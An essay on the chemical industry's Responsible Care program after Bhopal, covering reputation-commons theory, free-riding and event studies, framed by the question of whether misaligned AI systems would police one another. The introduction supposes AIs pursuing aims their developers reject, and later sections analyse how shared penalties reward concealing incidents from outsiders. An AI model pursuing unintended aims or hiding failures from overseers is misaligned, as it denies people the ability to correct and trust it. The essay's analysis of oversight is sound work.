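# Shared reputation and self-policing: the chemical industry after Bhopal and what it suggests about misaligned AIs

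## The Bhopal disaster and the founding of Responsible Care

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's code of conduct on environment, health and safety. Canadian chemical companies devised it, and the main US trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to Union Carbide, but the public came to distrust chemical companies generally, and the companies responded as a group. Scholars of business and regulation have studied the episode ever since because it bears on how groups behave when outsiders punish many members for the failure of one. The members may police one another, free-ride on others' efforts, or split up.

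The question also arises for misaligned AIs, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend and would reject. Suppose several such systems are in use, each with its own aims, and one does serious and visible harm. People may be unable to tell which of the others are dangerous, and may respond by restricting, shutting down or retraining AI systems as a class. Each misaligned system would then stand to lose from harm it did not cause, so it might have a reason to stop the reckless one in advance. People could count on the threat of such a backlash to supplement their oversight only if that reason were strong and preventing a failure were easier than hiding it. Chemical companies are an imperfect stand-in for AI systems, but they have faced a shared penalty for decades and have left records of how they responded.

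### The leak and the death toll

At about midnight on 2 December 1984, some 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a lethal gas, escaped from Union Carbide's plant and quickly killed thousands of people in the informal housing around it. Amnesty International's *India* (2024) estimates that more than 22,000 people have died early as a direct result of exposure, and deaths continue. More than 500,000 suffered injury or permanent harm.

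The death toll is still disputed. Outlook India's *40 Years Since Bhopal Gas Tragedy* lists four figures: 5,200 from Union Carbide, 5,479 from the government of India, 15,342 from the government of the state of Madhya Pradesh, and 19,417, up to 2009, from survivors' organizations. The counts differ partly because they cover different periods. The Canadian trade body in which Responsible Care began, now the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada (CIAC), puts the deaths within the first two weeks at about 8,000 in its *History of Responsible Care® Canada*. Union Carbide's figure for the whole disaster is lower than that two-week estimate, so timing can't explain all of the variation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), by the management scholars Barnett and King, uses a range of 3,000 to 10,000 and calls the leak the deadliest industrial accident on record.

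A toxic release at another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, soon followed. In *Reducing the Risk of Chemical Accidents*, a review of the law after Bhopal, Montgomery (1986) credited the two events with turning American attention to sudden releases of hazardous chemicals.

### How the blame spread

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favorable opinion of the US chemical industry as a whole fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavorable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. The figures come from the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the US trade association later renamed the American Chemistry Council.

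The association's internal papers contain similar numbers with different dates. Its *Expanded Public Outreach Program on Responsible Care* (1990), a board paper, cites one pollster's series in which unfavorable opinion rose from 40% to 58% between 1979 and 1989. In a separate series from the chemical company Du Pont, favorable opinion fell from 56% in 1965 to 14% in 1989, and unfavorable opinion reached only 37%. The trends in King and Lenox may therefore come from two different surveys. Either way, the industry's public standing fell steeply, but not all of the fall was due to Bhopal. The Du Pont series starts nineteen years before the leak, and the end points of each series alone do not show how much opinion changed after December 1984. The association's staff also compiled the figures to persuade directors that a "window of opportunity" for advertising was closing.

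The same paper reports another trend that was more threatening to executives. The share of the public that thought the industry was under-regulated grew from 57% in 1980 to 68% in 1988, and reached 74% in newer polls from October 1990. Distrust on that scale could lead to laws that bound every producer, including the careful ones.

A company's good conduct offered it little protection from the industry's reputation. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004) report in *Responsible Care* that Dow Canada measured public opinion at increasing distances from its plants in the early 1980s. People within six kilometres viewed Dow differently from the industry, while those farther away judged it by the industry's reputation. King and Lenox likewise write that only people within a few miles of a facility told companies apart. Both accounts trace back to Dow executive David Buzzelli, so they may rest on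 the same polling.

Insurers also became more reluctant to cover chemical firms. Barnett and King quote a 1985 trade report in which a broker said Bhopal had given underwriters "an excuse to say no". The report's author added that underwriters were ready to treat any operation with chemicals as another Bhopal, even one that posed no hazard to the public. This was a concrete form of the shared penalty, and it affected firms regardless of their record.

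Executives described their position in much the same way. Soon after the leak, Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, declared that this was "an industry issue", not a Carbide one. He had an obvious interest in spreading the blame. Buzzelli, who worked for a competitor, had no such interest, but he also recalled learning that a company with the best performance in the world would still be hurt by another company's accident. He said this after the program's launch, however, when the industry had a founding story to tell. John Johnstone of Olin Corporation, a former chairman of the association, was less polished, and feared that chemical makers would end up "in worse shape than the atomic industry". *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (LaPlante, 1998), a critical report for the campaign group U.S. PIRG, quotes his remark.

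### The Canadian model

Responsible Care is older than the Bhopal leak. Several accidents, including an explosion at a chemical factory in Seveso, Italy, had already damaged trust in the industry when the Canadian chemical industry's association wrote a one-page statement of policy in 1979. According to Moffet and colleagues, the statement was not binding. A dozen members signed it in 1983. When the association asked the rest to sign, several balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the text as a standard of due diligence after an accident.

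Bhopal ended the hesitation. According to CIAC's history, the board held a special meeting directly after the disaster, by which time 96% of members had signed, and voted unanimously to make the commitment compulsory. CIAC's *Responsible Care Timeline* dates that vote to January 1985, while Moffet and colleagues date the new membership rule to 1984. Specialists from member companies then turned the statement into six codes with 152 elements. A panel of outside experts and environmental and labour advocates criticized the drafts, usually over six or seven rounds.

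The Canadian companies had known for years that they shared a reputation, but only the disaster at another company's plant in Bhopal made them turn their voluntary promise into a compulsory one. They also hoped to prevent restrictive regulation, which they had watched multiply in the United States.

### The American program

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association's early response to Bhopal was narrower, a 1985 program on community awareness and emergency response. In the autumn of 1987 its board formed a Public Perception Committee, which Paul Oreffice of Dow chaired by 1988. The committee proposed that the association adopt Responsible Care, and over the summer of 1988 it put the idea to 118 industry leaders from 88 member companies. On 13 September, Robert Kennedy of Union Carbide reported that the executive committee recommended the proposal. The board approved it unanimously, with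 $250,000 and three staff for the rest of the fiscal year, according to the association's minutes (Chemical Manufacturers Association, 1988).

Later authors disagree about the founding date. The association's *1991-1992 Directory* (1991) records that members adopted the bylaw requiring participation on 30 October 1988. Debra Phillips, who was managing the program when she described it in the magazine *Quality Digest* in 2006, gives 31 October. King and Lenox, however, place the program's creation in October 1989, and Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), also dates the membership rule to 1989. The association's own minutes and directory, written close to the events, support 1988 for both the launch and the ratification. The later date probably reflects the fact that American members had principles to sign but no codes to carry out for about twelve months, until the board adopted the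 first code on 6 November 1989. Barnett and King start the Responsible Care period in their statistics after that year.

Each company's senior representative had to sign ten guiding principles, tell employees about the commitment, and instruct managers to make good-faith efforts to implement the codes. Signatories promised, among other things, to respond to community concerns, to report chemical hazards promptly to officials, employees, customers and the public, to help resolve problems from past waste disposal, and to work with government on laws and standards. The tenth principle, a promise to share experience and offer assistance to others who handle chemicals, comes closest to mutual oversight, but no principle obliged members to monitor other companies or report on them.

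Six codes spelled out Responsible Care in more than 100 management practices. The code on community awareness and emergency response came first, followed by pollution prevention in April 1990, process safety in September and distribution in November. The board planned to consider codes on employee health and safety and product stewardship (responsibility for a product from design to disposal) in 1992. Process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and accidental releases, is the most relevant to an accident like Bhopal, but American members did not get a code on it until almost six years after the leak. Barnett and King think that the association designed its community code to reduce concern about accidents, and they note the thousands of plant tours that companies gave under it. But that code may have come first simply because it built on the 1985 program and so was the easiest to finish.

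The codes set standards for procedures and left results to each company. A member had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but chose its own targets. King and Lenox point out that it could comply by phasing out a solvent, redesigning a production process or using less paper in its offices. Because members differed in size and circumstances, the association's original proposal for Responsible Care ruled out "any absolute or quantitative standard" and presented the codes as objectives that would fit alongside existing company programs. At the same 1988 meeting, directors discussed how to cut the toxic releases that companies had just begun to disclose under a new federal law. The chairman, Robert Forney, concluded that the association should "avoid industry-wide numerical goals" and might handle the matter through Responsible Care. This flexibility made unanimous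 agreement easier, but it also made it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company was making an effort.

Each company assessed its own progress every year and submitted the findings with its chief executive's signature. Nash writes that, at first, companies had no deadline and only a consultant who tabulated the results for the association knew how any individual member was doing. As a last resort, the board could expel a company that persistently disregarded the program, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote.

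In 1991 the association had about 185 members, with more than 90% of US capacity for basic industrial chemicals. Smaller producers outside it had no obligations under the program but could still benefit if the industry's reputation recovered. Members paid for publicity as well as safety work. In November 1990 the board approved a public outreach program for Responsible Care, costing about $4.1 million for the rest of that fiscal year and roughly $10 million in each of the next two. Comparing these sums with the $250,000 for the launch is not a fair measure of priorities, because companies paid for changes at their plants from their own budgets. But the association had two stated aims, better performance and better public perception, and it spent heavily on public perception before the last codes were ready.

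### From self-assessment to outside certification

Over the following decade, the association gradually made the program stricter. Nash describes the steps up to 2000, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) covers later years.

| Year | Change in the US program | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Members may opt for a review of their management systems by a team of industry managers and outsiders (Li and colleagues give 1996) | Nash |
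| 1996 | The board sets the end of 1999 as the deadline for implementing every practice | Nash |
| 1998 | Each member must set at least one performance goal and report progress publicly | Nash |
| 2000 | The board decides to rank members on parts of their performance and to circulate the ranking among them | Nash |
| 2002 | The association approves compulsory certification by outside auditors and adds a security code | Li and colleagues |
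| 2005 | The certification requirement takes effect, with the end of 2007 as the deadline for the first round | Li and colleagues |
| 2012 | The association approves new codes on product safety and process safety | Li and colleagues |

Phillips gives the association's reasons for overhauling Responsible Care in 2002. In 1988, 87% of the program went beyond legal requirements, but government had since caught up, and only 25% still did. Performance had leveled off in some areas. After fourteen years of self-assessment, few outsiders recognized or supported the program, though the association had built it to win them over, and some called for independent oversight. These reasons come from an insider, but they are unflattering enough to be credible.

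Under the new rules, outside auditors check a company's headquarters and a sample of its facilities, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. It can choose between the association's own standard, the Responsible Care Management System, and RC14001, which adds health, safety, security and other requirements to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Under either standard, the auditor certifies a management system. Certification does not commit a plant to a particular level of emissions or accidents, and Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents.

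The program keeps this basic form today. Third-party audits are still compulsory, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview*. Under the council's *Responsible Care Guiding Principles* (2025), members pledge to run plants in a "safe, secure and environmentally sound manner". The 1988 principles did not mention security, which was added to the program after the attacks of September 2001. CIAC counted 64 national associations with Responsible Care programs in 2025, and 96 of the world's 100 largest chemical producers take part. However, commitments have varied widely between countries. Moffet and colleagues compared national programs in 2004 and found that many associations did not make participation a condition of membership, and that many programs in developing countries had no outside verification.

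## Why a shared reputation works like a commons

When many people depend on a resource that none of them owns, each can damage it for the others, and nobody has much reason to protect it alone. The chemical executives who worried about one another's accidents faced a version of this problem. Economists and ecologists developed the theory of such problems for pastures, fisheries and political interest groups. Business scholars later applied it to an industry's reputation, which fits the theory well except that companies can sometimes restore their reputation without reducing the harm they cause.

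### From pastures to trade associations

The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its usual name in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A herder who adds an animal to a common pasture keeps all the profit from it, while everyone who uses the land shares the damage from the extra grazing. So each herder keeps adding animals, even as the pasture fails. Hardin thought pollution followed the same logic. He wrote that a factory owner whose property runs to the middle of a stream often has trouble seeing why he has no natural right to muddy the water flowing past. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", in which people accept limits because the same limits bind everyone else.

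Three years earlier, the economist Mancur Olson had reached a similar conclusion about groups with a common interest, such as farmers who would all profit from a tariff. Olson (2008) explains in an encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Collective Action*, that a farmer benefits from the tariff whether or not he pays dues to the organization that lobbies for it, and that his dues alone will almost never decide the outcome. If all members are identical, whoever acts for the group receives a tenth of what the action is worth in a group of ten, and a millionth in a group of a million. Two large firms can watch and bargain with each other, but in a very large group no member's contribution affects what anyone else decides, so the members have nothing to bargain over.

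Groups sometimes overcome this. If one member has far more at stake than the others, it may provide some of the common good by itself, and the smaller members benefit without contributing. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". Trade associations offer some evidence of it. Barnett, in *My Publications*, an annotated list of his own work, reports that associations tend to spend more when the profits of their largest members fall, but not necessarily when profits fall across the industry. Large companies thus seem to set the agenda as well as bear much of the cost.

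Groups can also use what Olson called selective incentives, rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member has contributed. American farm organizations deduct dues from the rebates that affiliated cooperatives pay to farmers, and doctors' associations offer members insurance and referrals. The US chemical association did something similar when it made Responsible Care a condition of membership. A company that refused the code would have lost its say in the association's lobbying.

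Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", according to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who did the most to qualify it. She found in case studies of aquifers, fisheries and forests that the users of a common resource often governed it themselves, without private ownership or state control. According to Barnett and King's summary, this worked when users could negotiate rules, observe one another and enforce their agreements. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, recounts how some New England lobstermen cut the buoys from the traps of people who overfish. The Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracized merchants who broke their commercial code.

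A sudden loss often prompts people to organize. Barnett and King note that lobstermen in Maine began to regulate themselves after the fishery's collapse closed important canneries. The Canadian chemical companies likewise made their pledge compulsory only after Bhopal. Businesses can also succeed at regulating themselves when the shared resource is physical and close by. At Niagara Falls, hotel owners agreed to limit development that would have spoiled the scenery, and nearby hotels became more likely to survive.

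Chemical companies meet Ostrom's conditions less well than lobstermen do. They can negotiate through a trade association, but competitors can't see most of what determines a plant's safety. Enforcement is even harder. Lenox points out that the law forbids companies to destroy a rival's property, and that antitrust rules prevent them from boycotting a rival together or raising its prices. Any punishment therefore depends on the punished company's consent, since it can leave the program.

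### How outsiders come to judge a group as one

A reputation is what outsiders believe, so the theory must also explain how they come to hold one belief about many parties. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, offered what he believed to be the first formal model. He defined a group's reputation as the average past behavior of its members, and argued that it matters only when outsiders observe individuals imperfectly. Outsiders who saw everything each member did would have no use for the group's record, and no member would gain by behaving well if outsiders saw none of it.

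The people in his model deal with a succession of new partners. Each partner decides whether to trust a person with a valuable task or to assign a less valuable one in which cheating does less damage. Some people never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists who weigh the gain from cheating against the harm to their prospects. In the simplest version, a partner discovers that someone has cheated in the past with probability x. When partners trust anyone with a clean record, opportunists stay honest if

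G < xδ(B − b)

Here G is the gain from cheating once, B − b is the extra amount a trusted person earns each period, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the person gives to the next period. Suppose B − b is 10 and δ is 0.9. If partners discover past cheating half the time, only a gain of more than 4.5 will tempt an opportunist. If they discover it one time in twenty, a gain of 0.5 is enough.

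The same people can also settle into distrust. If most opportunists cheat, many will have gone uncaught, so partners have good reason to suspect even those with clean records. Opportunists then gain nothing by being honest, so they keep cheating.

Tirole showed that a single bad episode can move a group from trust to permanent distrust. He supposed that a brief temptation leads everyone to cheat once, after which conditions return to normal. Those who cheated have less reputation to lose, so they keep cheating. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but partners cannot tell them from older members and will distrust them for some time. If this distrust lasts long enough, newcomers gain more by cheating throughout it than by keeping a clean record in the hope of being trusted later. Their cheating then leads partners to distrust the next generation too, which suffers from "the original sin of their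 elders". A crackdown that lasts one period has no effect once it ends. The journal version of the paper, *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), also gives conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

Collective blame that is heavy and lasting enough may therefore worsen a group's behavior instead of improving it, because people who will face suspicion whatever they do have less reason to be careful. The chemical companies could still hope to win back trust, but a company that saw no chance of doing so would have had little reason to spend money trying.

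Tirole also considered groups whose customers cannot observe individual members. Car buyers do not know who assembled their car, but the workers still have a reason to do the job well, because the manufacturer may find out about bad work and fire whoever did it. The manufacturer in effect polices its workers on the buyers' behalf. The threat works only if the manufacturer can trace bad work and the job is worth keeping. A firm with a poor reputation charges lower prices and has less to share with its workers, so they lose less if they are fired. A trade association is in a similar but weaker position. The US chemical association at first left members to assess themselves, and a company it expelled could go on selling chemicals.

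King, Lenox and Barnett extended this reasoning from people within one organization to companies within an industry. In a 2002 book chapter, *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem*, they argued that companies share a "reputation commons" whenever one company's actions change how observers judge another. Barnett and King explain that no such commons exists if observers can judge each company independently. Barnett and Hoffman's *Beyond Corporate Reputation* (2008) introduced a collection of research on managing an industry's reputation. In his notes on it, Barnett emphasizes that people often know more about an industry than about any particular company. Dow Canada's polling had found this among people who lived farther from its plants.

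### Ignorance and convenience

Outsiders may treat companies alike because they cannot tell them apart, or because separate treatment would cost too much.

People who know little about individual companies can reasonably think less of all of them after one fails. Companies that make close substitutes tend to use similar processes, so a failure at one is some evidence about the others. When contaminated spinach reached American shops, sales fell for all salad products, including those of companies with no contamination. People may also rely on a stereotype. *Changes in the Salience of Collective Reputations* (2025) describes how this leads them to treat every organization in a group as the same on traits they cannot easily observe. Governments can also struggle to tell companies apart. The US government could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged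 all chemical producers a fee to clean up the dumps.

Activists who cannot compare companies may choose a target for its visibility. Barnett and King give the examples of Starbucks and Nike, which faced protests over working conditions at their suppliers, although conditions at their rivals' suppliers were no better. The protests named individual companies, but every company in those industries risked becoming the next target.

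Outsiders may also treat companies alike for convenience, even when they know the companies differ. US water pollution rules often follow industry-wide guidelines. A single rule is easier to administer than a separate one for each plant, and it gives officials fewer opportunities to sell favors.

When outsiders can't tell which companies are safe, a company with a good record can show them, for instance by submitting to an outside audit. The audit won't help it against a law that covers the whole industry, unless the law exempts companies that pass. It's often hard to know which of these problems a company has. The insurers who turned away chemical firms after Bhopal may have been unable to identify the safe ones, or may have found it cheaper to refuse them all than to inspect each plant.

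Disclosure does not always inform the public either. Lenox observes that one company's figures mean little without comparable figures from its competitors, and that activists may even single out the company that published them because it is the only one they can examine. Careful companies therefore have a reason to want a common program in which everybody reports in the same way.

### Where the comparison with a fishery fails

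Megyesi and Mike (2016), in *Organising collective reputation*, argue that a shared reputation is structured like a common-pool resource, Ostrom's term for resources such as fisheries and pastures. They studied two groups of Hungarian winemakers who had set up quality controls to protect a joint reputation. The comparison fits the winemakers well because customers drink the wine, and many will eventually notice if its quality falls. The winemakers can then recover their reputation only by making better wine.

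The neighbors of a chemical plant cannot test its safety in this way. They judge it by accidents, news reports and what the company tells them, and companies can influence that judgment without changing anything at the plant. Fish stocks, by contrast, recover only if people catch fewer fish. Barnett and King list several ways an industry program could prevent sanctions without improving average performance. Members could lobby regulators together, agree on a consistent message or share the cost of television advertising. After an accident, they could quickly supply reassuring information.

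Companies could also protect their shared reputation by preparing the public for accidents. People's reaction to an accident depends partly on what they think it reveals about dangers they have not yet seen. Barnett and King cite research by Slovic and Weber, who note that a train wreck that kills many people may cause less public alarm than a small incident at a nuclear waste repository, because people understand trains and do not take the wreck as a warning of worse to come. An industry that explains its risks beforehand can therefore reduce the reaction to each accident without reducing the number of accidents. Such explanations may still be honest and useful to the people who live nearby.

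Perceptions can also worsen when conduct has not changed. After the attacks of September 2001, minor breaches of airline security that had previously drawn no comment led to press coverage and calls for stricter rules. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, an Amoco executive complained that his company had been "doing fine" until people painted it "with the same brush" as Exxon.

The two cases also differ in who is harmed. Fishers who take too many fish damage their own future catch, so a rule that solves their problem also saves the fish. A release of toxic gas injures workers and neighbors, and it harms other companies only through how outsiders respond. Companies might therefore solve their shared problem completely, so that accidents no longer harm them, without making workers and neighbors any safer.

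### Ten parties under one penalty

An example with invented numbers shows how a collective penalty affects each member's incentives. Ten parties share a reputation. Each has a 10% chance of causing an incident in any year, and every incident costs each party 10. On average there is one incident a year, so each party expects to lose 10 a year, 9 of it from incidents that others cause. A party can eliminate its own chance of causing an incident by spending 2 a year on precautions.

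A party that takes care saves itself 0.1 × 10 = 1 a year and saves all ten parties a combined 10. Unless something else intervenes, a party that considers only its own losses will not pay 2 to save 1, so it free-rides, and so do the other nine. Each then loses 10 a year, although universal care would have cost each of them only 2.

Unequal stakes change the result. A party that loses 30 from each incident, perhaps because it is larger or better known, saves 3 a year by removing its own risk. It therefore takes care without any agreement, as Olson would predict, and the other nine benefit without contributing.

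Some ordinary members may also cooperate while others free-ride. Suppose three of them agree to take care as long as all three do. Each pays 2 and saves 3. If one withdrew and the agreement collapsed, that member would lose its net gain of 1, so each has a reason to stay. The seven outsiders save 3 each and pay nothing, so they do better than the three, but the agreement can still hold. Lenox cites a related result by the economists Segerson and Dawson, in which some companies stay in a program because they fear it would fail if they left, as long as membership costs them less than the regulation or protests they would otherwise face.

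Whether a larger group makes free-riding worse depends on how the penalty is set. In the example, each incident costs every party 10 however many parties there are, as a new safety rule might. Adding members therefore doesn't weaken anyone's reason to take care, though it does make an agreement harder to reach. If the penalty were instead a fixed total of 100 per incident, divided equally, as a government cleanup charge might be, four parties would lose 25 each. Care would then save each of them 2.5, and all four would take it voluntarily. The example also assumes that losses add up. If one incident did as much damage as ten, as with what economists call a weakest-link good, care by one party would achieve little until the others took care too.

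Companies can still free-ride after joining a program. Lenox distinguishes members that improve their conduct from "laggards", which join for the legitimacy without improving. Some companies outside the program also improve on their own, while others do nothing. A program that admits laggards risks adverse selection, because membership is most valuable to companies with poor records to hide. Members that joined in good faith may also make less effort, because membership protects them from some of the consequences of a failure.

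### Policing

A party may do better by pressing its peers to be careful. If it makes one careless peer careful, it prevents a tenth of an incident a year on average and saves itself 1. A party acting alone therefore gains only if monitoring and pressing that peer costs it less than 1.

The group as a whole would benefit from any monitoring that costs less than 8, because a careful peer spends 2 and saves the ten parties a total of 10. But when monitoring costs between 1 and 8, each ordinary member would rather let another do it, so members free-ride on monitoring too. The party with 30 at stake would pay up to 3 for each peer it could make careful. Policing is therefore most likely to come from the largest or most exposed members, or from a body that all members fund.

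Such a body does not need severe punishments. A member that breaks an agreement to take care saves 2 and loses 1 from its own added risk, so it gains 1 a year. A fine of slightly more than 1 outweighs that gain if the monitors always catch shirkers, and a fine of slightly more than 2 is enough if they catch half. Both fines are small compared with the 8 a year that each party gains when everyone takes care.

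In practice, it is hard to detect carelessness before it causes an incident, and to punish a member that can leave. Authorities that fine a whole group to make its members watch one another rely on those members to know more about each other than outsiders do. This is plausible for lobstermen who work the same waters, but less so for companies that guard their production methods as trade secrets. Exclusion is an effective punishment if members value what they would lose, as Tirole's factory workers value their jobs. Barnett calls industry self-regulation "inherently unstable" because rivals must hold one another to stricter standards than the law requires.

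### Splintering

Nine-tenths of each party's expected loss comes from incidents that others cause. A party that persuaded outsiders to judge it separately could save up to 9 a year, compared with 1 from taking care or from reforming a single peer. Where separation is possible, it will often be the most attractive investment.

Its effect on safety depends on what outsiders accept as proof. Suppose they accept only an audit that careless parties fail. A party that spends 2 on care and passes avoids its entire expected loss of 10, so it will spend up to 8 on the audit. If outsiders find advertising equally convincing, a party can avoid 9 of that loss by advertising and spend nothing on care, leaving only the loss of 1 from its own incidents. It will then prefer care and the audit only if the audit costs at least 1 less than the advertising.

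According to Barnett and King, membership in a program can credibly distinguish good companies only if it is too expensive for poor performers but worthwhile for good ones. A credible outsider, usually an auditor, must also check compliance, and people must be able to reward or punish companies individually. The original Responsible Care program lacked the outside check. The need for individual treatment also rules out splintering in many cases where people penalize companies together because it is convenient, not because they can't tell them apart. For example, a separate reputation is worth little to a company that must obey the same new law as everyone else.

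*Managing Industry Reputation* (Winn, MacDonald and Zietsma, 2008) examines the tension between building up an industry's shared reputation and competing with other firms in the industry for a better individual one. The best performers gain most from a separate identity, but their records also help the group most. If they leave, the average conduct of the remaining members gets worse, and in Tirole's model the group's reputation falls with it.

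Splintering can still have a good result. If outsiders could trace every incident and make the responsible party bear the entire loss of 100, taking care would save each party 10 a year at a cost of 2. All ten would take care, and none would need to monitor the others. Collective penalties are a poor substitute for individual accountability, and people mostly use them when they can't hold individuals accountable.

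### Concealment

All of these calculations are for incidents that might happen. Once one has happened, each party is certain to lose 10 unless outsiders don't learn of it or don't connect it with the group. Hiding it saves each party 10, or 100 across all ten.

Concealment also largely avoids the free-rider problem that hampers policing. Monitoring a peer takes effort and mostly benefits others, whereas keeping quiet takes almost none. A witness that reports the incident loses 10, which it would not lose under individual accountability, so a collective penalty can silence the parties best placed to inform outsiders. Tirole describes a related motive among corrupt officials, who like to work with corrupt colleagues because those colleagues hesitate to denounce them for fear of being exposed in return.

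The temptation to hide an incident is weaker when outsiders punish a cover-up more heavily than the incident itself. If exposure doubles each party's loss from 10 to 20, hiding the incident reduces the expected loss only when the chance of discovery is below one half. Nobody could have hidden the deaths at Bhopal, but a slow leak into groundwater is easier to hide. Companies have more reason to choose concealment over prevention when the damage appears years later, few people know the cause and officials depend on the company for their data.

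The prospect of concealment also weakens the incentive to prevent incidents. The party with 30 at stake takes care because care costs it 2 a year and saves it 3. If it expects to hide more than a third of its incidents at no cost, care saves it less than 2, and it stops taking care. Publicity that softened the public's reaction would have the same effect if it cut this party's loss from each incident from 30 to below 20. The only member that had been taking care in its own interest would then have no reason to.

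## Share-price studies of accidents and their spread to other firms

A company rarely knows exactly how much another company's accident has cost it. It may pay more for insurance, wait longer for a permit or have to meet a new regulation years later, and nobody could reliably trace these effects to one event. Share prices provide a quicker estimate, because investors who expect an accident to bring stricter rules or weaker demand will pay less for shares in every company they think it will affect. Researchers have used these price movements to estimate how much Bhopal cost the chemical industry as a whole and to study whether Responsible Care reduced that cost.

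### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's return after some event with the return it would probably have had anyway. Researchers first take a period before the event, often about a year of trading, and estimate how closely the share follows the market. They then predict the share's return on the days after the event from what the market did on those days. The gap between the actual and predicted return is the abnormal return:

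AR = R − (a + bM)

Here R is the share's return on a given day, M is the market's return, and a and b come from the earlier period. Suppose a is 0 and b is 1.2, so the share usually moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%. If the market rises 0.5% on the day after an accident, the predicted return is 0.6%. If the share falls 0.4% instead, its abnormal return is −1%. Researchers add up these daily figures to get the cumulative abnormal return over several days.

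An abnormal loss shows that investors expected lower profits, but it does not show why, and they may have been wrong. The method also leaves out harm to workers and neighbors unless investors expect a company to pay for it. Because it measures only the reaction to accidents that happen, it would show no benefit from a program that prevented half of all accidents but did not change the reaction to the rest.

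### The weeks after Bhopal

In *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, Blacconiere and Patten (1994) found that shares in chemical companies other than Union Carbide fell significantly after the leak. Companies that had disclosed more about environmental matters in their earlier financial reports lost less. Blacconiere and Patten concluded that investors took such disclosures as a sign that a company was managing its exposure to future regulatory costs. These companies may also have had less to fear from regulation in the first place, or their shareholders may have already known the risks and so learned less from the disaster.

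Investors also used available information to distinguish between chemical companies when Congress passed the Superfund Amendments and Reauthorization Act of 1986, which expanded the federal program for cleaning up toxic waste. *Environmental Information and Market Reactions to Environmental Legislation* reports some evidence that companies with fuller disclosures again lost less. Companies that faced larger cleanup costs, according to government data, lost more.

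Competitors' losses after Bhopal were also small and brief. Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995), in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, divided Union Carbide's competitors into those that used cyanates or isocyanates, chemicals similar to the gas that leaked, and those that did not. Over the first five trading days, Union Carbide lost almost 26% of its value relative to the market. The companies with similar chemicals lost 1.9% and the others 1.2%, and both losses were only weakly statistically significant. The two groups were down 2.7% and 1.7% after about ten trading days, but within another ten they had fully recovered, while Union Carbide was still down about 26%.

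Kalra and colleagues think that investors lower a share's price after a disaster both for the bad news and for the uncertainty about what will follow, and that they reverse the second reduction as the facts become clearer. If so, investors soon decided that Bhopal would not do lasting damage to the rest of the industry. Executives and insurers were more alarmed, though they may have been more worried about another accident than about the effects of Bhopal.

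### Ninety-two smaller accidents

To find out whether Bhopal changed the reaction to later accidents, Barnett and King followed 735 companies with chemical operations from 1980 to 2000. They searched newspapers and wire services for terms such as "explosion" and "gas leak" and found 359 possible accidents. They kept the 123 whose date, place, severity and responsible company they could establish. They then dropped 15 in which nobody was hurt, because these were too minor to move even the responsible company's shares, and another 15 that coincided with other news about the company. They also excluded Bhopal as too extreme. This left 92 accidents, about a quarter of them fatal, and 30,751 observations, each recording one other company's cumulative abnormal return five days after one accident.

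The company responsible for an accident lost about 1% of its market value on average, and a further 2.6% if an employee died. Barnett and King then estimated the harm to other companies, which was largest for those with a plant in the same narrow line of business as the one where the accident occurred. An average accident cost these companies about 0.3% of their value before Bhopal, 1.1% between Bhopal and the end of 1989, and almost nothing from 1990, once Responsible Care had its first code. The 1.1% loss is about as large as the average loss to the companies responsible for accidents over the whole two decades.

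The increase after Bhopal matches what people in the industry said at the time. Dan Bishop, who ran environmental communication at Monsanto, complained that "every chemical incident becomes a national story now", and that even a minor spill reached the front page.

### Reassurance or a badge of quality

Responsible Care could have reduced spillover in several ways. Barnett and King could distinguish between them because each predicts a different pattern of losses.

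| Possible explanation | Expected pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole industry improves its conduct or lobbies more effectively | Accidents at any company do less harm to all other companies | No significant effect after allowing for whether the company at fault was a member |
| Membership is a badge of quality | Members lose less than non-members when another company has an accident | No significant difference |
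| Members reassure outsiders about their own plants | Accidents at members do less harm to all other companies | Significant reduction |

Before the program, an accident at a member of the trade association lowered other companies' share prices by 0.81 percentage points more than a similar accident at a non-member. After the program began, this difference shifted by 1.08 points in members' favor, so accidents at members did slightly less harm than accidents at non-members. Barnett and King also tested whether belonging to the program protected companies from accidents at fellow members and, separately, at non-members, and found no significant protection from either.

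After an accident at another company, investors did not favor members over non-members, as they would have if they had taken membership as proof of careful management. This is unsurprising, because the program had no outside audits at the time. Their reaction to accidents at members' own plants did change, and every company in the industry benefited. Barnett and King attribute this to the program's work with local communities, which could prepare people for accidents. They quote a city manager who had visited an Exxon plant and wrote, "I don't harbor the fears that I had", but who added that it was ludicrous to expect industry to be safe all the time. The association had also improved Chemtrec, a center that gave emergency crews information about the chemicals they were handling.

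This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Barnett and King did not measure how much any company told its neighbors, or whether members followed the code on community awareness. Share prices also can't show whether the reassurance was justified. Investors would react less to a member's accident if its plants had become safer and the accident looked like bad luck, but also if the company had only become better at public relations. King and Lenox found that members did not cut pollution faster than non-members, which makes the first possibility less likely.

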